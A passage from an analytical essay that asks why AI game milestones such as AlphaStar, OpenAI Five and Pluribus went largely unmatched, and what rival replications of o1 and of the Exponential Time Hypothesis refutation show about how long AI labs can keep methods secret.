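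| | Stratego | Mahjong |
|---|---|---|
| First result | DeepNash, 2022 | Suphx, 2019 |
| First match | Ataraxos, 2025 | NAGA, between 2020 and early 2023, or LuckyJ, July 2023 |
| Gap | About 3 years | 1–4 years |
| Known serious attempts by rivals | 1 | 3 |
| Successes | 1 | 2 |

In the attempt-rate model, a rival has a 95% chance of matching the result within three years if the hypothetical game is often tried and fairly easy. The chance is 14% for the rarely tried game and also 14% for the very hard one. Stratego could resemble any of the three, because a single three-year gap is consistent with success rates from about one per century to slightly more than one a year.

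We can learn a little more from the number of failures. The very hard game would produce about six failed attempts in three years, and we know of none at Stratego after DeepNash. But if outsiders hear of only one failure in ten, there is a 56% chance that they would hear of none even at the very hard game. In mahjong, two of the three attempts succeeded, so the chance of success per attempt could be anywhere from 9% to 99%.

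Stratego also violates the model's assumption that the chance of success stays constant. Ataraxos depends on a training method and a search method that Sokota and various co-authors published in 2023 and 2024. A team trying to match DeepNash in 2022 would have had to invent them first. The chance of success therefore rose while nobody outside seemed to be trying, and cheaper computing contributed little to the rise.

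This section covers Stratego and mahjong because a returning rival succeeded in each, so the two cases can't be used to estimate how often such attempts succeed. Other teams may have gone back to other games and given up without saying so. Goku's shortfall is on record because a public agency published an evaluation of the project. A company whose program got stuck at 7 dan would have had no reason to disclose it.

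A published shortfall may not be final. In March 2020, NAGA had played almost 10,000 games and was about two dan weaker than Suphx, so anyone counting attempts that month would have counted it as a failure.

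## Why laboratories stopped competing in games

By the end of 2019, the teams behind AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and Pluribus had all stopped trying to make their programs stronger. They partly explained the decision in announcements at the time, but those announcements were also publicity. Some participants have since given longer accounts, with the advantage of knowing which research succeeded.

### What the makers said

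Before the match against OG, OpenAI said it played Dota 2 because the game was a testbed for general-purpose AI and let the public experience modern AI. In his speech on the day, *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*, Greg Brockman called the match the program's final public event but expected OpenAI to do other Dota projects. Two days later, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it was retiring OpenAI Five "as a competitor" but would continue its Dota work. It wanted to study how a program could learn from less experience and how AI could cooperate with people.

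Little public work on Dota 2 followed. Rerun and the full paper, both from 2019, completed the old project. The researcher who led the Dota team that year has since worked on Minecraft and language models, according to the Computer History Museum's *David Farhi*. OpenAI seems to have gradually stopped working on Dota 2 after saying it would continue.

OpenAI also left the full game unfinished. After its defeats in August 2018, it spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. The program reached about the 95th percentile of players with the new heroes and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match against OG. OpenAI had not yet investigated why, but thought the problem could be solved. In a blog post the day after the match, Irpan (2019) doubted that OpenAI would add more heroes, because it had no further public event planned and the extra heroes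 would need much more computing power. If he was right, difficulty and lack of reward both played a part.

Scientific American reported in October 2019 that DeepMind considered its benchmark met and the StarCraft II challenge complete. Noam Brown, who said he was done with poker, had been interested in more than the game. He told Fortune that most real-world strategic interactions involve hidden information, multiple opponents or both.

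Brown and DeepMind both kept working with games. Brown helped build CICERO, which reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and shifting alliances, according to Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023). DeepMind took up Stratego. Michaël Mathieu, one of 20 researchers whom Vinyals and colleagues list as equal contributors to AlphaStar, was the first author of the 2023 study on learning StarCraft II from recorded games. So these researchers had not lost interest in games by 2019, but they stopped trying to win the ones they had already won, as one would expect if a repeat is worth much less than a first success.

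### Whether DeepMind declared victory early

Some forum commenters think DeepMind saw that beating the best players would take another breakthrough, and called the project complete instead. In their view, AlphaStar won through excellent control of its units and a few well-practised openings, and adapted too little to its opponents. One commenter adds that a champion-level version would have been prohibitively expensive because AlphaStar took so long to train and Blizzard changed the game so often.

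Several facts fit this explanation. Programs had beaten the world's best players at chess and Go, but AlphaStar had not done so at StarCraft II. Dave Churchill, the reviewer who doubted it was near champion level, told Scientific American that it was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before. The mistakes Liu found in the recorded games also fit the explanation.

AlphaStar fell short of the best players, but that does not establish why DeepMind stopped. The commenters inferred the motive from the games, and another commenter objected that nobody could be certain without inside knowledge. AlphaStar's rank had also risen between its last two rounds of tests. There is no sign that its progress had stalled by then, though it might have soon afterwards.

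Even if the commenters are right, their argument explains only why DeepMind did not go on to challenge the world champion, not why no rival has publicly matched AlphaStar's Grandmaster result with all three races, which DeepMind had already shown was possible.

### What the first success earned

A famous game result attracts staff. In the interview *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor* (2025), two leaders of the Dota project say that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, persuaded them to work on AI. Sidor first applied to DeepMind, which rejected him. OpenAI also used its own results to recruit, inviting readers to apply for jobs in its posts about the win over OG and its defeats the year before.

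Success in a game can also attract money. Brockman testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that Musk had supported turning the non-profit laboratory into a for-profit company, especially after its success in Dota brought it attention. Miller (2026) describes that success as a win over the world champions. But Musk left OpenAI's board in early 2018, more than a year before the match against the champions, OG, so Brockman was probably referring to 2017, when an earlier OpenAI program beat a leading professional in a one-on-one game. Brockman was also responding to Musk's accusations, so he had a reason to stress Musk's support.

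Researchers had chosen these games in advance as tests for the whole field. DeepMind called StarCraft a "grand challenge", and Brown and Sandholm called multiplayer poker "a recognized AI milestone". The first team to reach a milestone gets most of the credit. A second team can still seek a narrower distinction, as SenseTime did when it called DI-star the most powerful open-source AI model for StarCraft II.

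For OpenAI, the most valuable result may have been learning how far existing algorithms could scale. It had expected to need more sophisticated methods, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which splits a long task into smaller ones. Pachocki recalls that the team scaled up existing algorithms to find out where they would fail, and planned to rethink its approach once they did. The algorithms kept working, and the project turned into two years of scaling them up.

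Brockman gave a similar account in court. According to AIChief's *Brockman talks Dota 2*, he said the first bot trained on 16 processor cores, and the team doubled the number every week and got a bot twice as good each time. He must have been simplifying, because at that rate the project would have reached the 128,000 cores it used in June 2018 after only 13 weeks. OpenAI published this valuable lesson about scale, so other laboratories could apply it to their own problems without training a Dota program.

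A second team would have had to repeat the engineering. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, recorded in 2017, Sidor said that most of the project was engineering, and that a good engineer was much more valuable to the team than someone who spent months on exotic models. Such work is hard to present as a new method, but it leaves a company with a training system and people who know how to run it. OpenAI also used its system, Rapid, to train a robotic hand to turn a block. A rival that came second would gain the same kind of benefit, especially if it had no such system yet.

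A second team's academic reward depends on what it can present as new. Clancy found that scientists lose citations when a competitor publishes first, but leading conferences still accepted the papers on SCC and ROA-Star. The title of the ROA-Star paper describes a training method and doesn't mention ROA-Star's games against professionals. This fits the common belief that conferences prefer new methods to repeated results. But two accepted papers can't establish that preference, because nobody publishes a list of the repeats that conferences rejected.

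### The pull of language models

In May 2020, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, then the most powerful language model. Soon afterwards it launched its first commercial product, a service that gave developers access to models like it, according to OpenAI. VentureBeat reported that by 2021, tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 apps. OpenAI had never released a product based on its Dota program.

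GPT-3's success helps explain why so few laboratories returned to games, though it can't be why the makers of these three projects stopped, since all three had publicly ended by December 2019. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that once GPT-3 was trained, the way forward was "fairly obvious" inside the company. He adds that pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model, occupies an entire data centre for months. A laboratory that uses its chips and engineers for a game has to delay other work.

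The condition that a rival will try if *p·V* > *C* leaves this out, because it assumes that the team has nothing better to do. If *B* is the expected profit from the team's best alternative, the condition becomes

*p·V* − *C* > *B*.

A company can stop attempting games even though they are no harder and success is worth no less than before, because its staff and chips can earn more elsewhere. Suppose an attempt costs $5 million and has a 50% chance of earning $12 million, for an expected profit of $1 million. That is worth pursuing if the staff and chips would otherwise be idle, but not if they could make an expected profit of $3 million from language models.

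OpenAI also closed its robotics team, which suggests that its priorities changed in general. The team had spent years teaching a robotic hand to handle a Rubik's Cube. McGrew says that OpenAI had pursued robotics to demonstrate the power of machine learning, not for commercial reasons. OpenAI left the field even though it had not declared robotics solved and the work did not depend on a game publisher's permission or on professional opponents.

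Some of its best-known researchers made the same move. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, credits Pachocki and Sidor with the decision to scale up that led to the Dota result. He writes that they later led the pre-training of GPT-4 and helped develop the first ideas behind OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Pachocki is now chief scientist. These careers show that experience running very large training projects on a game was valuable elsewhere. But Altman was praising two exceptional colleagues, and most of the Dota team may have done something different next.

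Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy*, that the whole field's focus on games in those years was "a misstep". He thinks researchers needed language models first, because a program that starts with no knowledge of the world rarely earns a reward to learn from. He says his own work on a program that used web pages through a keyboard and mouse also came too early. He was speaking in 2025, after language models had succeeded. Pachocki remembers the same period more favourably, since his Dota project worked. Neither of them gives a reason for beating the same game again.

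Tencent, however, evidently still considered games worth some of its researchers' time. Its ROA-Star and LuckyJ both date from 2023, months after ChatGPT had made language models the centre of the industry's attention.

### Permission, professional players and game updates

A team with the right method and enough computers could still have trouble proving that its program was as good as the original. Blizzard made it easy to train a StarCraft II program by providing an interface for researchers, as 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI wins 10-1 against professional StarCraft II players* describes. But although Blizzard opened the game's official ranking to AlphaStar, the Chinese teams had no access to it.

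Professional players were easier to recruit, but they still took time and money. Brockman thanked "dozens of test teams" for helping OpenAI, as well as OG, who had taken time out of their tournament schedule. One of AlphaStar's authors belonged to Team Liquid, a professional esports club. A laboratory offering the first chance to play a machine that might beat the world champions probably finds volunteers more easily than one offering the second, though this is a guess. There is better evidence that the obstacle was small, since inspir.ai and Tencent both found professionals to play, and the $50,000 that Facebook paid its poker players would be a small part of the budget for a project like AlphaStar.

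Game updates make an old program less useful as a benchmark. OpenAI removed a hero called Lich from its pool because version 7.20 of Dota 2 had changed his abilities significantly. The program that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the one that had lost eight months earlier, in August 2018. But OpenAI had to play those games on the latest version of Dota 2, while the older program had trained on an earlier one. OpenAI acknowledged that this favoured the newer program and that it had no other way to compare them.

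A rival can avoid part of this problem by using an old version of the game. Tencent used the same StarCraft II map for both of its programs, three years apart. But professionals practise for current tournaments, so an old map may put them at a disadvantage.

These obstacles make an attempt harder and limit what a successful team can claim. The lack of an official rank probably mattered most, because only Blizzard could grant one. None of these obstacles stopped a team from building a strong program and testing it privately against professionals.

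### Why some companies tried anyway

SenseTime has been the most open about its reasons. In its announcement, it credits DI-star's fast training to SenseCore, its computing platform, and lists what it offers game companies, including AI opponents and tools for creating game content and art. The general manager of its game division says SenseTime wants to promote AI across the video game industry, and the company released DI-star's code partly for that reason. Press releases usually promote products, so this one is better evidence of how SenseTime used the result than of why it began the project.

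Tencent's work on Honor of Kings had a direct commercial use, since Tencent publishes the game. Its two attempts at StarCraft II are harder to explain, because Blizzard owns that game. Tencent may have wanted experience it could apply to its own games. The papers on TStarBot-X and the 40-hero Honor of Kings program both date from 2020, which fits this guess but does not confirm it.

inspir.ai's motive is the least clear. Its early demonstration of SCC at a major conference would suit a company looking for attention, customers or staff. That too is a guess.

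The obvious generalisation is that companies attempted these games when they had a commercial interest in them. The attempts described so far support it only in part:

| Attempt | Connection with the maker's business | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent, Honor of Kings | Publishes the game | Strong |
| SenseTime, StarCraft II | Sells AI tools to game companies and runs a computing platform | Fairly strong |
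| Tencent, StarCraft II (two attempts) | Publishes other games | Weak |
| inspir.ai, StarCraft II | None stated | Unclear |
| Goku, mahjong | Students with a public grant, who wanted to build a tool for professionals | Weak |
| Ataraxos, Stratego | University team with no evident product | Against |

A commercial interest is also too easy to find once we know who tried, because almost any technology company could use a better training system or some publicity. Companies may have made the StarCraft II and Honor of Kings attempts mainly because they could afford the computing, which few university groups could. Ataraxos supports this explanation, because the computing was cheap and a university team took on the game without any obvious commercial motive.

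Valve and Blizzard are the clearest examples of companies that had a strong commercial interest from the start, but neither has announced a program of its own at the level of OpenAI Five or AlphaStar. Each could have used a strong program in its own game, as Tencent did, and neither needed anyone's permission. Both had helped the laboratories that built OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, and may have felt that this gave them enough of the publicity without the expense.

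## What these cases show about keeping AI methods secret

Someone who knew only the dates of the game results could reason as follows:

1. In 2019, three teams reached a level of play that no program had reached before.
2. Seven years later, few public systems have matched them, although the AI industry has become far richer.
3. If rivals had known how to match them, some would have done so.
4. A leading laboratory can therefore keep its methods to itself for years.

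This inference is easy to draw, but nobody seems to have defended it in print, and the writers on AI policy mentioned earlier expect improvements to leak quickly. A more cautious version is that the leaders may one day be so far ahead, and so unwilling to publish, that nobody can repeat their work. The games are not evidence for this, though it may turn out to be true.

The argument fails at step 3, the assumption that rivals wanted the results. There is no public record of a serious attempt to match them in Dota 2 or six-player poker. Step 4 depends on the methods being secret, but all three teams published theirs in detail. A competent team could write most of what they held back, such as the working code of Pluribus. Step 2 is also only partly true, since ROA-Star has publicly matched AlphaStar's January version.

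The earlier model of attempts shows how little a long gap proves when few people try. Suppose that either the makers have a perfect secret, so that every outside attempt fails, or they have no secret and each attempt succeeds with chance *p*. With a perfect secret, a gap of *t* years is certain. Without one, its probability is exp(−*a·p·t*), where *a* is the number of attempts per year. The gap therefore favours the perfect secret by a factor of

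1/exp(−*a·p·t*) = exp(*a·p·t*).

Suppose the gap is seven years and each attempt has a 50% chance of success. With two attempts a year, the factor is about 1,100, which should raise an initial 20% probability of a perfect secret to above 99%. With one attempt every ten years, the factor is only 1.4, and the probability rises to 26%. If nobody tried, it stays at 20%.

Even the lab that produced an unmatched result may no longer be able to reproduce it. Three years after announcing DeepNash, DeepMind could not offer a match against it because the code no longer worked. Staff leave and old software stops running on new machines, so a lab that wanted to run its 2019 program again might have to rebuild much of it.

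### Which results test a secret

The makers of a system may publish its method or keep it secret, and in either case rivals may or may not want the result, which gives four combinations. Rivals count as wanting the result if at least one capable rival was willing to pay for an attempt to match it.

| | Rivals wanted the result | Few or no rivals wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| **Method mostly published** | Mahjong after Suphx, StarCraft II with one race | Dota 2 after OpenAI Five |
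| **Method mostly secret** | The training of OpenAI's o1, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis before its release | OpenAI Five's unreleased training code |

The time rivals take to match a result after its method is published reflects how hard the work is, including any know-how the paper left out, but only if they want the result. Otherwise, it reflects only their lack of interest. OpenAI Five's training code has stayed private for seven years, but nobody is known to have needed it, so those years don't show how long OpenAI could have protected something valuable.

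We can learn how long a secret lasts only from results that are both secret and wanted by rivals. None of the three game systems meets both conditions. Poker comes closest, because the owners of private bots may want a program like Pluribus very much, but they would hide any success.

The categories are not sharply divided. A laboratory can publish its main idea and keep the settings secret, and a result that no rival would spend $10 million to match may attract several if the cost falls to $1 million. A method can also change category as soon as someone else publishes it.

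### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI released a preview of its model o1 on 12 September 2024. The model works through a problem in a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI kept the training method private and showed users only a summary of the reasoning. It said it did this partly for competitive advantage.

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later, on 20 November. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1's preview, it released the finished model, R1, with its weights and a paper on how it had trained it. By DeepSeek's figures, R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, compared with 79.2% for the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 was slightly behind, at 71.5% against 75.7%. By these figures, DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics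 and nearly matched it in science, though it could not replicate o1 because there was no published method to follow.

The method that worked was fairly simple. DeepSeek's model writes a group of answers to each problem, and software checks the final results. If answer *i* earns a reward *rᵢ*, its advantage is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group).

If the model writes four answers and only one is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the right one more likely. DeepSeek published this variant of PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. In an experiment that used only this kind of training, with no worked examples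 of reasoning, DeepSeek raised a model's AIME score from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check how closely this resembles o1's training. But Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, congratulated DeepSeek that month on independently finding some of the core ideas behind o1.

The 130 days leave out the time OpenAI had the method before it announced the model. In November 2023, the press reported on a reasoning project there, then called Q*. If that project had already found the core of the method, OpenAI had it to itself for about 14 months, and for most of that time few outsiders knew there was anything to look for.

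The announcement also revealed a lot about the method. OpenAI said that it had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, and that the results improved with more training and more time to think. It also published several full examples of the reasoning. A rival could therefore rule out many other approaches and, perhaps more importantly, knew that this one worked. DeepSeek's paper describes two other approaches that the company tried without success, and a team with no hint might have spent longer on them.

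Rivals could also use o1. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' output, a practice called distillation. DeepSeek later wrote that the web pages in its training data included text generated by OpenAI's models, but that it had not included this text deliberately. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, which would have limited how much anyone could copy from it. The experiment that started without worked examples also suggests that DeepSeek did not need copied reasoning, although its starting model may have learned something useful from those web pages.

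Other companies also built reasoning models. Alibaba released a preview of one in November 2024, and Google released one in December. Moonshot, another Chinese company, reported results close to o1's on the same day that DeepSeek released R1. At least four companies thus tried to build something like o1 within about four months. That is more serious attempts than companies are known to have made to match AlphaStar in four years.

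### Two refutations of the same hypothesis

In October 2026 two laboratories reached the same mathematical result with much less contact than DeepSeek had with o1. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions on *n* yes-or-no variables can all hold at once. Trying every combination takes about 2^*n* steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm needs exponentially many steps, at least 2^(*c·n*) for some constant *c* above zero.

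OpenAI's model proved this false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, OpenAI's algorithm replaces the constant *c* with a quantity that grows like

log log *n*/√(log *n*),

which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. It shrinks very slowly. Leaving out constant factors and taking logarithms to base 2, it is still 0.97 for a million variables. The result matters for theory and has little immediate practical use, so what a laboratory stood to gain was mainly credit.

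| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | An internal Claude model finds the core of Anthropic's algorithm |
| 25 October | Date on OpenAI's paper |
| 26 October | OpenAI announces its result |
| 27 October | Anthropic posts its paper |
| By 28 October | Two outside researchers post simpler proofs |
| By 28 November | A still more elementary refutation is available |

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives the date of 16 October, credits the model with finding the core algorithm without human input, and describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent. If the date is right, Anthropic's model cannot have learned from OpenAI's public announcement in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which came ten days later. OpenAI published before Anthropic, so it could not have learned from Anthropic's paper. The dates do not show which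 model found a proof first, because OpenAI's may have had one well before 25 October.

Private hints are harder to exclude, and a dispute the month before shows how they spread. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that on 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI said it started work on 1 September. According to the programmer Simon Willison, two mathematicians had been working on the problem for almost a year, with help from AI models, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. They then heard that OpenAI had heard that Anthropic had solved "a major open problem". When they contacted OpenAI, they learned it had a team working on a related problem with a similar approach.

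This is one side's account of a quarrel over credit. Still, even a rumour with no mathematical content can help a rival. A rival who hears it has reason to think that current models may be able to solve a problem that looked hopeless, so an attempt is worth the money. In the terms used earlier, the rumour raises the rival's estimate of *p*, and a laboratory with a strong model can begin the same day.

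The hypothesis had stood for 27 years. If refutations arrived at a constant rate of one every 27 years, the chance of another within a given month would be about 0.3%. Two laboratories produced one at nearly the same time because both had recently built models strong enough to find it, so the 27-year wait was no guide to how long the second discovery would take.

Outsiders took about two days to simplify the result once it was public. Cook (2026) wrote about a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH* a month after the announcements.

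A proof, though, fits in a paper, and anyone with the right background can check it without a data centre, while a method for training models may depend on thousands of lines of code and on staff who know which settings fail. The case shows that two laboratories with similar tools can make the same discovery at almost the same time, but not how quickly a laboratory with weaker tools could have made it, or how long either of the two could have hidden the methods used to build its models.

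### How far behind followers are

The most common measure of followers' progress compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models, which companies let people use but do not release. Several groups have estimated the delay:

| Estimate | How it compares models | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Its own index, which combines many tests | 3 months |
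| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | The same index | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8–10 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | An index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis | 2–3.5 months |

The larger delay measured on private tests may be more accurate. Developers can train towards a public test, either deliberately or because its questions have spread across the web, and followers may do this more than leaders.

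The estimates also disagree about the trend. On the combined public and private tests, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025. On the Artificial Analysis index, it was close to its widest a month earlier, at 9.8 months, and has narrowed since. The size of the gap depends heavily on which models are compared. The 9.8 months is the time between Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and DeepSeek V3, an ordinary language model from December 2024. SemiAnalysis instead compares DeepSeek V3 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, which gives a delay of about seven months. By the same firm's scores, open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 16 months after OpenAI first offered it to developers in March 2023.

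None of these figures measures how long a method stayed secret. They start when a company releases a model, and the company may have had the method for months by then. They leave out closed rivals, who may have caught up sooner. Followers can also learn from the outputs of the models they are trying to match. And a follower may be late because it lacks chips, even if it knows exactly what to do.

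Mertens and colleagues tried to separate methods from computing power. Across all the models in their data, which end in March 2025, techniques specific to one company explain 14–18% of the differences in performance. They express each advantage as the increase in training computation that would have had the same effect. In their estimates, ten times as much computation raises the log-odds of a right answer on a broad test of knowledge by 0.79. An advantage worth a factor *k* therefore raises them by

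0.79·log₁₀(*k*).

Applied to a model that scores 50%, this gives:

| Source of the advantage | Worth this much extra computation | A score of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own techniques, compared with small developers | 2.3 times | 57% |
| Progress shared by the whole field, early 2023 to late 2024 | 7.5 times | 67% |
| Microsoft's own techniques, compared with small developers | 60.5 times | 80% |
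| Growth in the computation used for the top models | About 5,000 times | 95% |

Microsoft's large advantage may not depend much on secret methods. Mertens and colleagues count good datasets and "teacher models" among a company's own techniques, and Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on text that larger models had written. A company with access to a strong model can gain that kind of advantage. Efficiency also varies a great deal within companies. After adjusting for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile use computation 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. A company with a lasting secret method would presumably use it more consistently.

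One can also convert such an advantage into time. If a rival's computing power grows by a factor *g* each year, the rival needs ln(*k*)/ln(*g*) years to make up for an advantage worth a factor *k*. At an assumed fourfold growth per year, a 2.3-fold advantage lasts about seven months, even if the rival never learns the method. The leader's computing power also grows during that time, so the rival only reaches the level the leader had at the start.

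These estimates suggest that scale has mattered more than secrets among the leading models. They are less informative about reasoning models like o1, because few existed by March 2025 and because the calculation includes only the number of parameters and the amount of training text. It does not account for methods that let a model think longer before answering.

### What secrecy and know-how can still do

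Followers lost time working out what the papers left out. Tencent had to develop much of AlphaStar's imitation learning for itself. Rerun needed only 18% of the computing that OpenAI Five had used, so having the right code and settings could cut a team's computing by up to a factor of 5.5.

A factor like that can stop rivals completely. Suppose a success is worth $10 million, a team has an 80% chance of achieving it, and an attempt costs $2 million with the right know-how. The expected return is $8 million, so the team should try. If an attempt without the know-how costs 5.5 times as much, or $11 million, the team should not try. A modest secret can therefore protect a modestly valuable result for a very long time, even though a rival willing to lose $3 million on average could match it.

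This weakens the claim that lack of interest, rather than secrecy, explains the game results. Rivals' interest depends partly on how much work and money a project takes, and withholding code increases both. The effect was probably small for Pluribus, which cost so little to train, and larger for AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, where rivals would have had to write a lot of software. But $11 million would not have stopped companies that could afford billions of dollars of data centres if they had badly wanted a Dota program.

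The leading laboratories may also guard their current methods more closely than anyone guarded a game program. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models could publish. DeepMind, by contrast, published most of AlphaStar's method.

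Some advantages are hard to copy even when everybody understands them. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies an area where closed laboratories can clearly stay ahead, possibly because they train their models directly on user feedback. A rival that knew every detail of this training would still need users to provide the feedback.

### The opposite mistake

The games also don't show that AI secrets are short-lived or not worth protecting. Rivals took a year or two to work out what DeepMind had left out of its AlphaStar paper, but DeepMind had already given them the difficult part. Nobody knows how long they would have needed with only a press release and a few recorded matches. SCC's developers began in roughly that position, and their system went on to beat professionals, but DeepMind published its full paper before they finished.

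The record of broken secrets is also biased, because outsiders can study only the secrets that have at least partly come out, and those probably lasted less time than the rest. People know about o1's method because DeepSeek published something like it. If a laboratory found a better training method in 2023 and nobody else has found it since, that method does not appear on any list of examples.

A short lifetime can still be valuable. Four months' lead may decide which company wins a large customer, or give a laboratory time to fix a dangerous weakness before others can exploit it. And the expected lifetime is not the same thing as the benefit of protecting a secret. Suppose rivals rediscover a method independently at a rate of *r* per year, and it leaks, through theft or departing staff, at a rate of *ℓ* per year. If both happen at random, the average time before some rival has it is

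1/(*r* + *ℓ*) years.

Good security lowers *ℓ* but not *r*. The table shows what a laboratory would gain by stopping all leaks, if it would otherwise have one a year on average.

| Rediscoveries per year (*r*) | Average lifetime with one leak a year | Average lifetime with no leaks | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 months | 10 years | 9 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 2.4 months | 3 months | Less than 3 weeks |

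Security helps most with methods that rivals are unlikely to find for themselves. If a method could stay exclusive for ten years, theft would be by far the biggest threat to it, and the laboratory should spend more on security. Someone who believes methods can last that long may wrongly conclude that the laboratory can relax. These methods may also be left unguarded by people who think every secret gets out within months.

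### What a security planner should count

A planner needs to estimate *r*, and it helps to know how many rivals seriously tried to match a result, what resources they used, and what they already knew when they started. The length of time a result has gone unmatched does not provide an estimate.

| | Serious attempts by rivals | Cost of an attempt | What rivals had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | None on record in Dota 2 | At least $2 million in computing | The method, most settings and several of OpenAI's mistakes |
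| o1 | At least four companies in about four months | For DeepSeek, about $0.3 million for the final reasoning training, plus nearly $6 million for the model it started from | The main idea, a few examples of the reasoning, and o1's answers |
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Two laboratories, both successful | For Anthropic, 14 million tokens of output from an unreleased model | Perhaps rumours |

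As with the games, these cost figures need careful reading. DeepSeek's figures leave out salaries and failed experiments. Anthropic's 14 million tokens would cost $700 at an assumed $50 per million, but only a company that had already built the model could get the result at that price. The relevant cost for a planner is what the next rival would have to pay, given what it already owns.

What leaked is the hardest to establish, because a leak can be anything from a stolen file to a remark at a conference. It helps to record separately whether rivals knew that the result was possible, whether they knew which general approach had worked, and whether they knew the details. OpenAI revealed the first two when it announced o1, and protecting the details then delayed its competitors by a few months. If it had used the model only internally, they might have taken much longer to start looking for the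 method, but OpenAI would have had no product to sell.

A laboratory also knows, as outsiders do not, how often its own researchers have worked out a competitor's unpublished method, how long they took, and which clues helped them. If they usually manage it within a few months of an announcement, the laboratory should expect competitors to work out its own methods about as quickly.
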